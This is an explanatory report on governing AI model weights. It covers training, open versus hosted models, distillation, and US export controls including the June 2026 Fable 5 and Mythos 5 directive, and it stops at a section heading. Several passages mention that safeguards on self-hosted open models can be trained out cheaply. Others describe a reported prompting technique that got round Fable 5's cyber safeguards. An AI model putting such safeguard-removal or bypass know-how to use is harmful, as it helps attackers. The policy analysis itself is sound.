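# Governing trained AI models: attribution, enforcement and distribution

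## What trained model weights are and why they are hard to govern

A trained AI model is physically a file of numbers called weights. Together with a short description of how to arrange them, the weights are the working model. Whoever holds the file can copy it at almost no cost, alter it, rename it and run it on any machine with enough computing power. Most law on dangerous technology developed around things that are much harder to copy, such as machines and chemicals, or things that do nothing by themselves, such as documents, and weights fit neither group well.

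### How training produces weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by large tables of weights, passes the results through many further layers of the same kind, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Before training, the weights are random and so are the predictions. Training repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The software feeds in a stretch of real text, looks at the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. If the right token got 2 percent, the error is 3.9; if it got 90 percent, the error is 0.1. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a slight change would lower the error, and the software moves every weight a little that way:

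new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Training sets a model's weights, rather than a person writing them by hand, and nobody can simply read a skill from them. The file has no separate section for writing malware that someone could remove while leaving the rest intact, and it doesn't contain the maker's name.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes far more about its methods than most developers, describes the whole training sequence in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its largest model has about 375 billion parameters (here, another word for weights). In pretraining, the stage that takes most of the computing, the team ran the prediction step over 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then over about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Next, it trained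 five separate versions, each on its own kind of task (search, office work, tool use, science, following instructions). In this stage, the model attempts a task, an automatic checker scores the result, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The team then merged the five versions into one model and trained it on demonstrations. The final weights take up 758 gigabytes.

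Running a model takes an architecture, software and chips as well as the weights. The architecture and software are easy to get once a developer has published them. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, a copy of the repository for Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, holds 118 files. Ninety-six of them are weights, most about 17 gigabytes each, while the configuration file that describes the architecture is 7 kilobytes. Free programs can use these files to run the model.

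In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the Beijing developer Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors that do a model's arithmetic. The smallest K2-Horizon model is a 2.2-gigabyte file that its team built for phones. A rule that works through chips can therefore do a lot to control who runs K3, but almost nothing to control who runs the small model.

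### Who can change, log or switch off a model

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet, often through an API (a programming interface). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, cautions that most models called "open" come with only their weights, without the training data or code that would let an outsider rebuild them. A leaked model is one whose weights got out against the developer's wishes, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023.

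For governance, what matters is who keeps control over a copy in use.

| | Who can change it | Who can log its use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider | The provider, or a government with power over the provider |
| Open-weight model | Anyone with a copy, for that copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
| Leaked model | The developer for its own service; each holder for a stray copy | Whoever runs the copy | The developer for its own service; each holder for a stray copy |

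There is a real example of the switch in the top row. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the American developer Anthropic a letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to an article in the National Law Review, most of the world lost access, and Fable came back only on 1 July. The article describes the leading Chinese models as downloadable and free of an American off switch.

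A provider that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts. Once the weights are on someone else's machine, that person decides which filters to keep and can train refusals out of the model. CAISI, the US government's office for testing AI models, noted in its July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist trick prompts. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of removing safeguards from a newer model by the same developer at a few thousand dollars of computing.

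A developer can move a model down the table, from hosted access to published weights, but can't move it back up. Moonshot offered K3 only as a hosted model from 16 July 2026, then published the weights on 27 July for anyone to download, modify and run (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Before 27 July, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 from everyone. Since then, others could keep running the model even if Moonshot closed its own service. NVIDIA, for example, lists K3 on its own model platform.

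An open-weight model and a leaked one are technically alike and look similar in most of the table, but they differ legally. Someone who downloads published weights has a licence and usually no reason to hide, so a developer or regulator can at least contact the larger users. Someone with a leaked copy has no licence to revoke and a strong reason to conceal it.

### Copying against training

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits each would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual repository is 1.56 terabytes, probably because the 4-bit format stores extra scaling numbers and some parts of the model keep higher precision. It fits on a single two-terabyte drive. Downloading it takes about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, and about three and a half hours over a fast home connection of one gigabit.

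The cost of making the file is harder to determine. In July 2026, Rooprai of Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, rented from Alibaba, supply a key part of the computing behind the Kimi models. Reuters could not confirm the report. The Next Web went further, stating that Moonshot trained K3 on that cluster. It also noted that Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal. Neither outlet gave a training time.

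K3's training time can still be estimated roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time. NVIDIA's page lists the amount of training text as undisclosed. If it was 15.1 trillion tokens, the same as for the largest K2-Horizon model, 20,000 Hopper chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need about two weeks. The true figure is likely higher because this estimate leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and everything after pretraining. Training would therefore take a 20,000-chip cluster at least two weeks, compared with 19 minutes to transfer the weights over one cable.

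The figures for training and copying are both more certain for a smaller model. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) puts the pretraining compute for a 30-billion-parameter language model at about 460,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, or 52 years on a single chip. At 16 bits per weight, the finished model is about 60 gigabytes, and the same 10-gigabit link copies it in 48 seconds.

Chip controls can therefore delay the creation of a model, perhaps by a lot, but they don't delay copying it once it exists. If the model is as big as K3, they can also somewhat limit who is able to run a copy, but a user without 64 accelerators can rent them or pay a company that already has the model running.

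### Derivative models and distillation

Most people who download a model modify it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, defines a derivative as a model that takes another model's weights and then goes through further training, compression or merging. Sharing only an architecture or code does not make a model a derivative. The K2 Team took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family but trained its own weights from scratch, so those three are not derivatives of Qwen3 under this definition.

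Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on new material. It costs far less than the original training run because the model already has its general abilities. A month after the K3 weights appeared, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) wrote in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that their company, Applied Compute, had used K3 as the base for a coding agent and now offered customers the means to fine-tune it themselves.

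Merging combines the weights of two or more related models arithmetically, most simply by averaging them number by number. The K2 Team's merge of its five specialists took a few minutes and kept most of each one's gains. A merged model has several parents, so its origin can't be attributed to just one model.

The most common form of compression stores each weight less precisely. The software company Red Hat made *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) by reducing an earlier Kimi model from 16 bits per weight to 4, which cut the file size by about 75 percent. Almost all the numbers in the new file differ from those in the old one, but the model does nearly the same things.

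Distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights file. A developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, collects the answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce answers like them. The training step is the one described above, applied to different text. Distillation is often ordinary engineering, a way to get a small, cheap model from a large, expensive one, and the K2 Team used a form of it to finish its smallest model. It becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to somebody else. The Standard reported that the White House has alleged this about K3 itself, and that the Chinese embassy in Washington calls the charge unfounded.

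Keeping a model's weights on a server does not prevent distillation, because the student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, but it does leave the provider with logs of who requested them. The student's weights may have started from random numbers or an unrelated open model, so comparing them with the teacher's need not reveal distillation, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Attribution, enforcement and distribution

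These properties leave governments and developers with three problems. Attribution means identifying the model or developer a given model came from. Enforcement means applying a rule to copies that already exist. Distribution means controlling who receives the weights.

Attribution currently depends largely on uploaders being honest about which model they started from. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), and the field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified. *modelDNA* cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60 percent of the models have no documented parent. Some of those models have no parent, but many others surely do, since Luong counted over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

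Suppose a government forbids its contractors to use a certain open-weight model. A small firm abroad has already fine-tuned that model, compressed it and uploaded it under a new name, leaving blank the field that identifies the parent model. A second firm builds the result into a customer-service product, and a contractor buys the product. The contractor has unknowingly broken the rule, and the agency that wrote the rule has no list that includes the product. The House committees describe this pattern in their report. They say that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, and that finding those derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

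Weak attribution makes enforcement harder, but enforcement can also weaken attribution. The agency will mostly catch contractors whose suppliers filled in the field truthfully. Once suppliers notice this, they have a reason to leave the field blank, so a stricter ban can make the records worse. Wide distribution makes both problems worse, since every new holder is another person who can alter the model and whom the agency would have to find.

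Restricting who gets the weights in the first place depends on a single decision, made before anyone knows much about how people will use the model, and a single leak undoes it. It also still requires attribution, because a website that agrees to block a restricted model has to recognise it when someone re-uploads a changed version under another name.

### A chip, a drug and a leaked document

A chip is a physical object in one place. Few factories can make advanced chips, and every additional chip has to be manufactured and shipped. Governments can therefore license exports, count shipments, inspect data centres and seize smuggled stock. They can also remove hardware already in use, though slowly. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which the US government had judged a danger. The programme could work because each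 radio was on a particular tower, whereas copies of model weights cannot be inventoried this way.

A drug regulator can demand trials before sale, license the manufacturer, restrict supply to people with a prescription and recall a bad batch. Testing before release carries over to model weights fairly well, and so does restricted supply for as long as the model stays hosted. Recall does not, because a downloaded model never runs out, whereas a patient who uses up a pill has to get the next one from a supply chain the regulator can reach. The holder of a model can also retrain it the day after approval, while an approved drug stays the same molecule.

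Model weights are as easy to copy as a leaked document. Courts can punish the person who leaked a document and order known publishers to take it down, which makes it harder to spread but doesn't make it secret again. Weights are easier to contain than a document in that running K3 requires a room full of accelerators, which a government may be able to find even if it can't find the copies. But copies of weights can be harder to identify. A search for a few distinctive sentences will find most copies of a document, while a fine-tuned and compressed model can differ from the original in nearly every number and still work.

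Four policy positions start from these facts. One would license the most capable models and access to them. Another would focus on chips and trade, where there are still physical objects to count. A third would leave published weights unrestricted, on the ground that restrictions burden lawful users and miss the rest. A fourth would have developers register their models and disclose what they built them from. These positions differ over values and over four questions of fact: whether investigators can trace a copied or modified model to its source, whether anyone can prove that a developer trained on another model's outputs (distillation), whether rules can reach copies already in circulation, and whether governments or developers can limit access before a model spreads. Registration depends heavily on tracing, and trade penalties for distillation require proof that it happened. If rules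 can't reach copies already in circulation, the case gets stronger both for leaving published weights alone and for stopping some weights from being published. Licensing achieves little unless access can be limited for long enough to matter.

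## The case for licensing models and access to them

A licensing rule for AI can cover a model's weights or access to the model. A rule on weights requires a developer to get government permission before sending the file abroad or giving it to a foreign company. A rule on access requires permission before the developer lets certain people use a model that never leaves its servers. The United States adopted a rule on weights in January 2025 and never enforced it. In June 2026 it imposed an access rule on a single company, by letter, and withdrew it 18 days later. The law supports licensing weights fairly well, but only an access licence covers people who use a hosted model, and its legal basis is much weaker.

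### Why weights look like controlled technology

Export law has long covered knowledge as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), are the main US rules for civilian items that also have military uses. Under the EAR, an engineer may need a licence to email the manufacturing process for a controlled chip to a factory abroad, just as she may need one to ship the chip. She may also need one to explain the process to a foreign colleague in the next office, unless he is a permanent US resident. The EAR treat that conversation as an export to his home country, called a deemed export.

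Model weights arguably fit export law better than a blueprint does. Someone with a blueprint still has to build the machine, while someone with the weights can run the model on rented chips. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the weights fit export law more cleanly than anything else a government might try to control about a model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the fullest official argument for controlling model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips several months, but a rival that steals or buys the weights can skip the training. Controls on weights therefore close a gap left by controls on chips. BIS added that having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

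BIS used the ease of copying as an argument for licensing. Because a leak is so hard to undo, it argued, the decision that matters is the one made before the first transfer. BIS also argued that delay is useful in itself, because it gives evaluators time to study each generation of models and build defences before the weights spread. This is probably the best argument for a licence, since a year's delay helps defenders even if the model then leaks.

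### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It added a new entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that can require an export licence. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) that took 10^26 or more arithmetic operations to train. That total included fine-tuning but not collecting and cleaning the data.

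The threshold of 10^26 operations was high. On the assumptions used earlier to estimate K3's training time, the 20,000-chip cluster that reportedly supplies Kimi K3's developer would need nearly five months to reach it. If K3 trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. BIS chose that level because weights for models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. It used computing as a proxy for ability because more computing generally produces a better model and developers set their computing budget before they start. BIS conceded that better measures might emerge. K3 suggests they would be useful, because a developer with efficient methods can build a very large model and stay well under the threshold.

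The licence requirement applied to every country, but a licence exception (a standing permission that replaces individual applications) covered companies with headquarters in the United States or in one of 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could hold the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could therefore store its model in a Brazilian data centre without applying. If a Brazilian company wanted the same file in the same data centre, the developer would have to apply, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

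To use the exception, an exporter had to make sure that whoever held the weights had put specified protections against diversion in place. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet these security requirements, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. It also exempted the foreign employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export requirement for weights, so a developer in San Francisco would not have needed a licence to share weights with its own Indian or Chinese engineers.

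BIS also claimed authority over some foreign models through a foreign direct product rule. If a developer abroad trained a closed model above the threshold on chips or servers subject to the EAR, the model's weights became subject to the EAR too. BIS had found that many foreign developers were using such hardware.

BIS added a warning sign for cloud providers, red flag 28, to its compliance guidance. It applied when a provider rented out computing to train a covered model for a customer whose parent company was based outside the United States and the 18 allies. The guidance warned of a substantial risk that the finished weights would go abroad without a licence and that the provider would have aided the violation. It advised providers to ask the customer about its plans and, if they included export, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

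The BIS rule required a licence only for model weights. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API. BIS presented this as a strength of the design, since people everywhere could benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places.

### How a new open model moved the line

Two exemptions removed open models, and everything weaker than them, from the category. The first follows from the EAR's general exclusion of "published" technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as an open-weight model on a public website. Developers could also build on such a model, as long as their extra training took no more than 25 percent of the total operations or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold at the time, and judged that for now the benefits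 to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks.

The second exemption covered closed models less capable than the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free to download. It used training compute to measure capability. An exporter had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that matched the best open model on a range of common benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than that needed no licence under 4E091.

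Suppose an American developer has a closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and so needs a licence to send it to the Brazilian company. A developer in another country then publishes a better model, and US government evaluators judge that matching it would take 2 × 10^26 operations. The effective threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and the American model drops out of the category. The threshold can't fall again, because nobody can unpublish the open model.

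The exemption's logic is hard to fault, but it lets whoever publishes the best open weights, possibly a Chinese company, partly determine the scope of an American security control. The control is useful only to the extent that the best closed model is ahead of the best open one, and it would cover nothing if open models caught up. The exemption also has two technical weaknesses. First, the number of operations "needed" to match a model depends on who does the training, and BIS itself noted that closed developers had private methods for getting more from the same computing. Second, an average over common benchmarks can hide a dangerous speciality, so a closed model that was mediocre overall but exceptional at finding security holes would be exempt.

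### Dropped in May 2025, removed in November 2026

Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it planned to rescind the rule. The agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the announcement had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Many later accounts wrongly describe the rule as rescinded from that point, or even from Trump's return to office in January. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the same GAO decision found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress.

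BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The interim rule, which was mainly meant to restrict remote use of advanced chips, took effect on 19 November. ECCN 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months but was never enforced, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

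When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, its regulations still contained 4E091, a control written for model weights. That control did not cover API access, so it would not have done what the department wanted.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the company's own chronology, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round some of its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

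Anthropic received the letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, a group that BIS had specifically exempted in 2025.

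Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a regulation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The speed suits an emergency, but the company gets no chance to argue beforehand, and its competitors can't tell what standard the government applied.

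The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, within hours.

The two sides disagreed about whether the finding was serious. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and repair its flaws. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. The report included one piece of code that exploited a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had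 a great deal of money at stake. If the results are right, the order kept foreigners from using something they could get elsewhere, which BIS's second exemption was designed to prevent.

On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to identify every legal authority behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A customer sued on 23 June.

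The government partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic, the law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, the version with fewer safeguards was back in limited use while the one with more safeguards remained unavailable. That makes some sense if the government was worried about who had access, since it knew who the Mythos partners were.

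Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as covering deemed exports too. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. It had also trained a new classifier, a small model that blocks suspect requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

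Supporters of licensing can take encouragement from how quickly the order worked. The government got the hosted model switched off the same evening, which no order could achieve for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. It also obtained new safeguards in under three weeks. But the order was a very blunt tool, partly because nobody had prepared for it. A developer with months of warning could have built a way to check its customers, and might have kept the model running for many of them.

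Critics stress the damage abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that foreign governments and businesses learned from the shutdown that depending on American AI is a risk. They note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and that Chinese open models have grown from under 2 percent of traffic on the routing platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The timing weakens both examples. Z.ai must have trained its model well before 12 June, so the order can have affected only the marketing, and most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before then too. Their point about staff is stronger. They report that up to 70 percent of technical employees at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Not all of them are legally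 foreign nationals, but a ban that includes employees could still lock many engineers out of the model they are supposed to fix.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The legal argument turns on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein separates three possibilities.

| What the licence covers | Whom it reaches | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign recipients of the file, and foreign staff who work with it | Fairly small, since the weights are the technology itself |
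| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | The user never receives the weights or the source code |
| Particular outputs | Foreign users who receive controlled information | The government has to show which controlled item the output helps with |

The June order fell in the second row. The government's best practical argument is that a foreign intelligence service wants the model's capabilities and doesn't particularly need its weights. If a hosted model writes working attack code for a foreign spy, it hardly matters that the weights stayed in Virginia. Commerce can also argue that people with access to a model can use distillation to obtain the technology. Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese developers doing this.

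Lutnick also cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for applying section 744.22(b) to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

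The larger difficulty is that a deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but does not see the weights, architecture or code.

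The essay also compares a model's answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make handing over object code a release, the possibility of distilling a model from its answers shouldn't make answering a question one. The analogy is good, but it helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code out of the country is still an export of software. Distilling a model also takes an enormous number of answers, so the risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk querying, but hardly a ban on helping a Canadian with a contract.

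In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position that letting users abroad run software remotely in the cloud is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied on the opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

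Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. BIS had lobbied for it, according to WilmerHale, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027. It is awkward for BIS to ask Congress for an authority and then act as if it already had it, although an agency can change its mind, and a bill that would clarify a power doesn't prove that the power is missing.

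The theory in the table's last row avoids much of this. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet that definition, for instance if they help someone build controlled tools for cyberattacks. Such answers are clearly released, because the user receives them. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but no outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help with. It also points out that future answers don't exist yet, so access to the model is at most potential access to them. These are good objections to the June order, but weaker ones to the theory. BIS could write a narrower rule that requires a licence for supplying specific kinds of attack code to foreigners, and developers could comply by filtering. Such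 a rule would depend on whether the filters work, which the two sides were already disputing.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published material because Fable 5 was so widely available. This defence looks weak, because the exclusion depends on whether the technology itself is public, and although hundreds of millions of people could use the model, nobody could download it and pass it on. For an open-weight model, the same exclusion is close to decisive. The EAR therefore give developers an odd incentive to publish their weights, since a company that keeps them on a server, where it can still filter and log requests, risks a licence requirement that it could avoid by publishing them.

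Other laws only partly fill the gap. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", a limit rooted in free-speech concerns. Under the law as of June 2026, the critics had the stronger argument. Commerce had a strong case for controlling the weights, an arguable case for controlling some outputs, and a poor one for controlling all foreign access.

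### A lawsuit without a ruling

A court might have settled the question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, a litigation-software start-up with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint, which asserted a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion asked the judge to strike the order down and indicated that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

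A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The case ended without a ruling on whether access is an export. The government can still send another such letter, and in the June correspondence Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). BIS has since gone further on a related question, claiming power over some remote use of computing in the November 2026 chip rule without waiting for Congress. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it.

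### What a licensing law would have to settle

The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would provide only part of a licensing system. It would let BIS control remote use of items covered by the EAR, but the control list has had no entry for model weights since 19 November 2026, so BIS would also need to add a new one. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, ECCN 0Y521, in which BIS could publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer, instead of writing to one company at a time.

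Even then, an export licence would fit the problem poorly. The alarm in June was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. Requiring a licence to deploy a model to anyone, at home or abroad, would address that danger better. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something close to this in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. Under his proposal, the government could block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a predictable process, and perhaps in one that smaller competitors would find expensive, but the proposal includes an assessor and a stated ground for refusal, both of which Lutnick's letter lacked.

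The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government review of new models before release and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, disclaimed licensing. They add that China already requires a security assessment and an official filing before a public AI service can launch, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This is decent evidence that review before release doesn't have to stop an industry. However, the Chinese process is also used to police political content, and it doesn't measure how well a review would catch dangerous abilities.

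The hardest part would be deciding when to refuse a licence. Computing power is easy to measure but, as K3 suggests, only a rough guide to what a model can do. Refusing a licence whenever a safeguard can be bypassed would be far too strict, since Anthropic itself expects that every current model has some bypass. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right and much weaker models could do the same. A licensing authority would have to run such tests itself before a model's release. Anthropic has promised the government early access for this purpose,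 but the promise is voluntary and doesn't bind other developers.

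## The case for controlling chips and trade instead

A government that can't recall published weights can still make the next set harder to produce. Supporters of this approach would control developers' access to chips, computing time, software, customers and banks. Khawam (2026) argues more modestly, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

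The United States has four main levers of this kind.

| Lever | What it stops | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, wherever those companies operate | Chips already in China, chips made there, and every model already trained |
| Remote-access rule | Large rentals of advanced chips in data centres outside the United States | Small rentals, and anyone else's use of a Chinese model |
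| Entity List | Supplies of US-controlled goods, software and technology to a named company | The company's own sales, fundraising and publishing |
| Blocking sanctions | Almost all dealings between Americans and a named company | Probably the copies of its models that people already have |

These measures do not remove the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation, but they affect whether and when a Kimi K4 arrives and how much money its developer makes.

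### Chip licences

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

A chip that does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers gets the same score in both formats. A manufacturer therefore can't get under a limit by quoting the chip's speed in a different format.

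Exporting chips as powerful as the H100 to China has required a licence since 2022. According to Mondaq, the requirement also covers companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or parent company is in China, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

For most of that time, BIS presumed that it would refuse license applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this in January, and BIS now considers applications for some chips case by case. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 TPP and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia's H200 qualifies at 15,832 TPP, but the newer B200, at about 36,000, doesn't. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists further conditions, including proof that US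 customers have enough supply, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards on who can use the chips remotely.

Chip shortages also affect developers after training, because a hosted model needs chips for every answer. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described this problem in mid-2025, when Moonshot had just released an earlier Kimi model and was apologising for how slowly its service ran. A developer without enough Nvidia chips to serve its customers could publish its weights so that foreign companies with plenty of chips could host the model instead. Chinese developers have other reasons to publish, such as attracting users, but chip controls meant to slow Chinese AI probably added one and so helped put more Chinese weights into circulation.

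### The remote-access rule of November 2026

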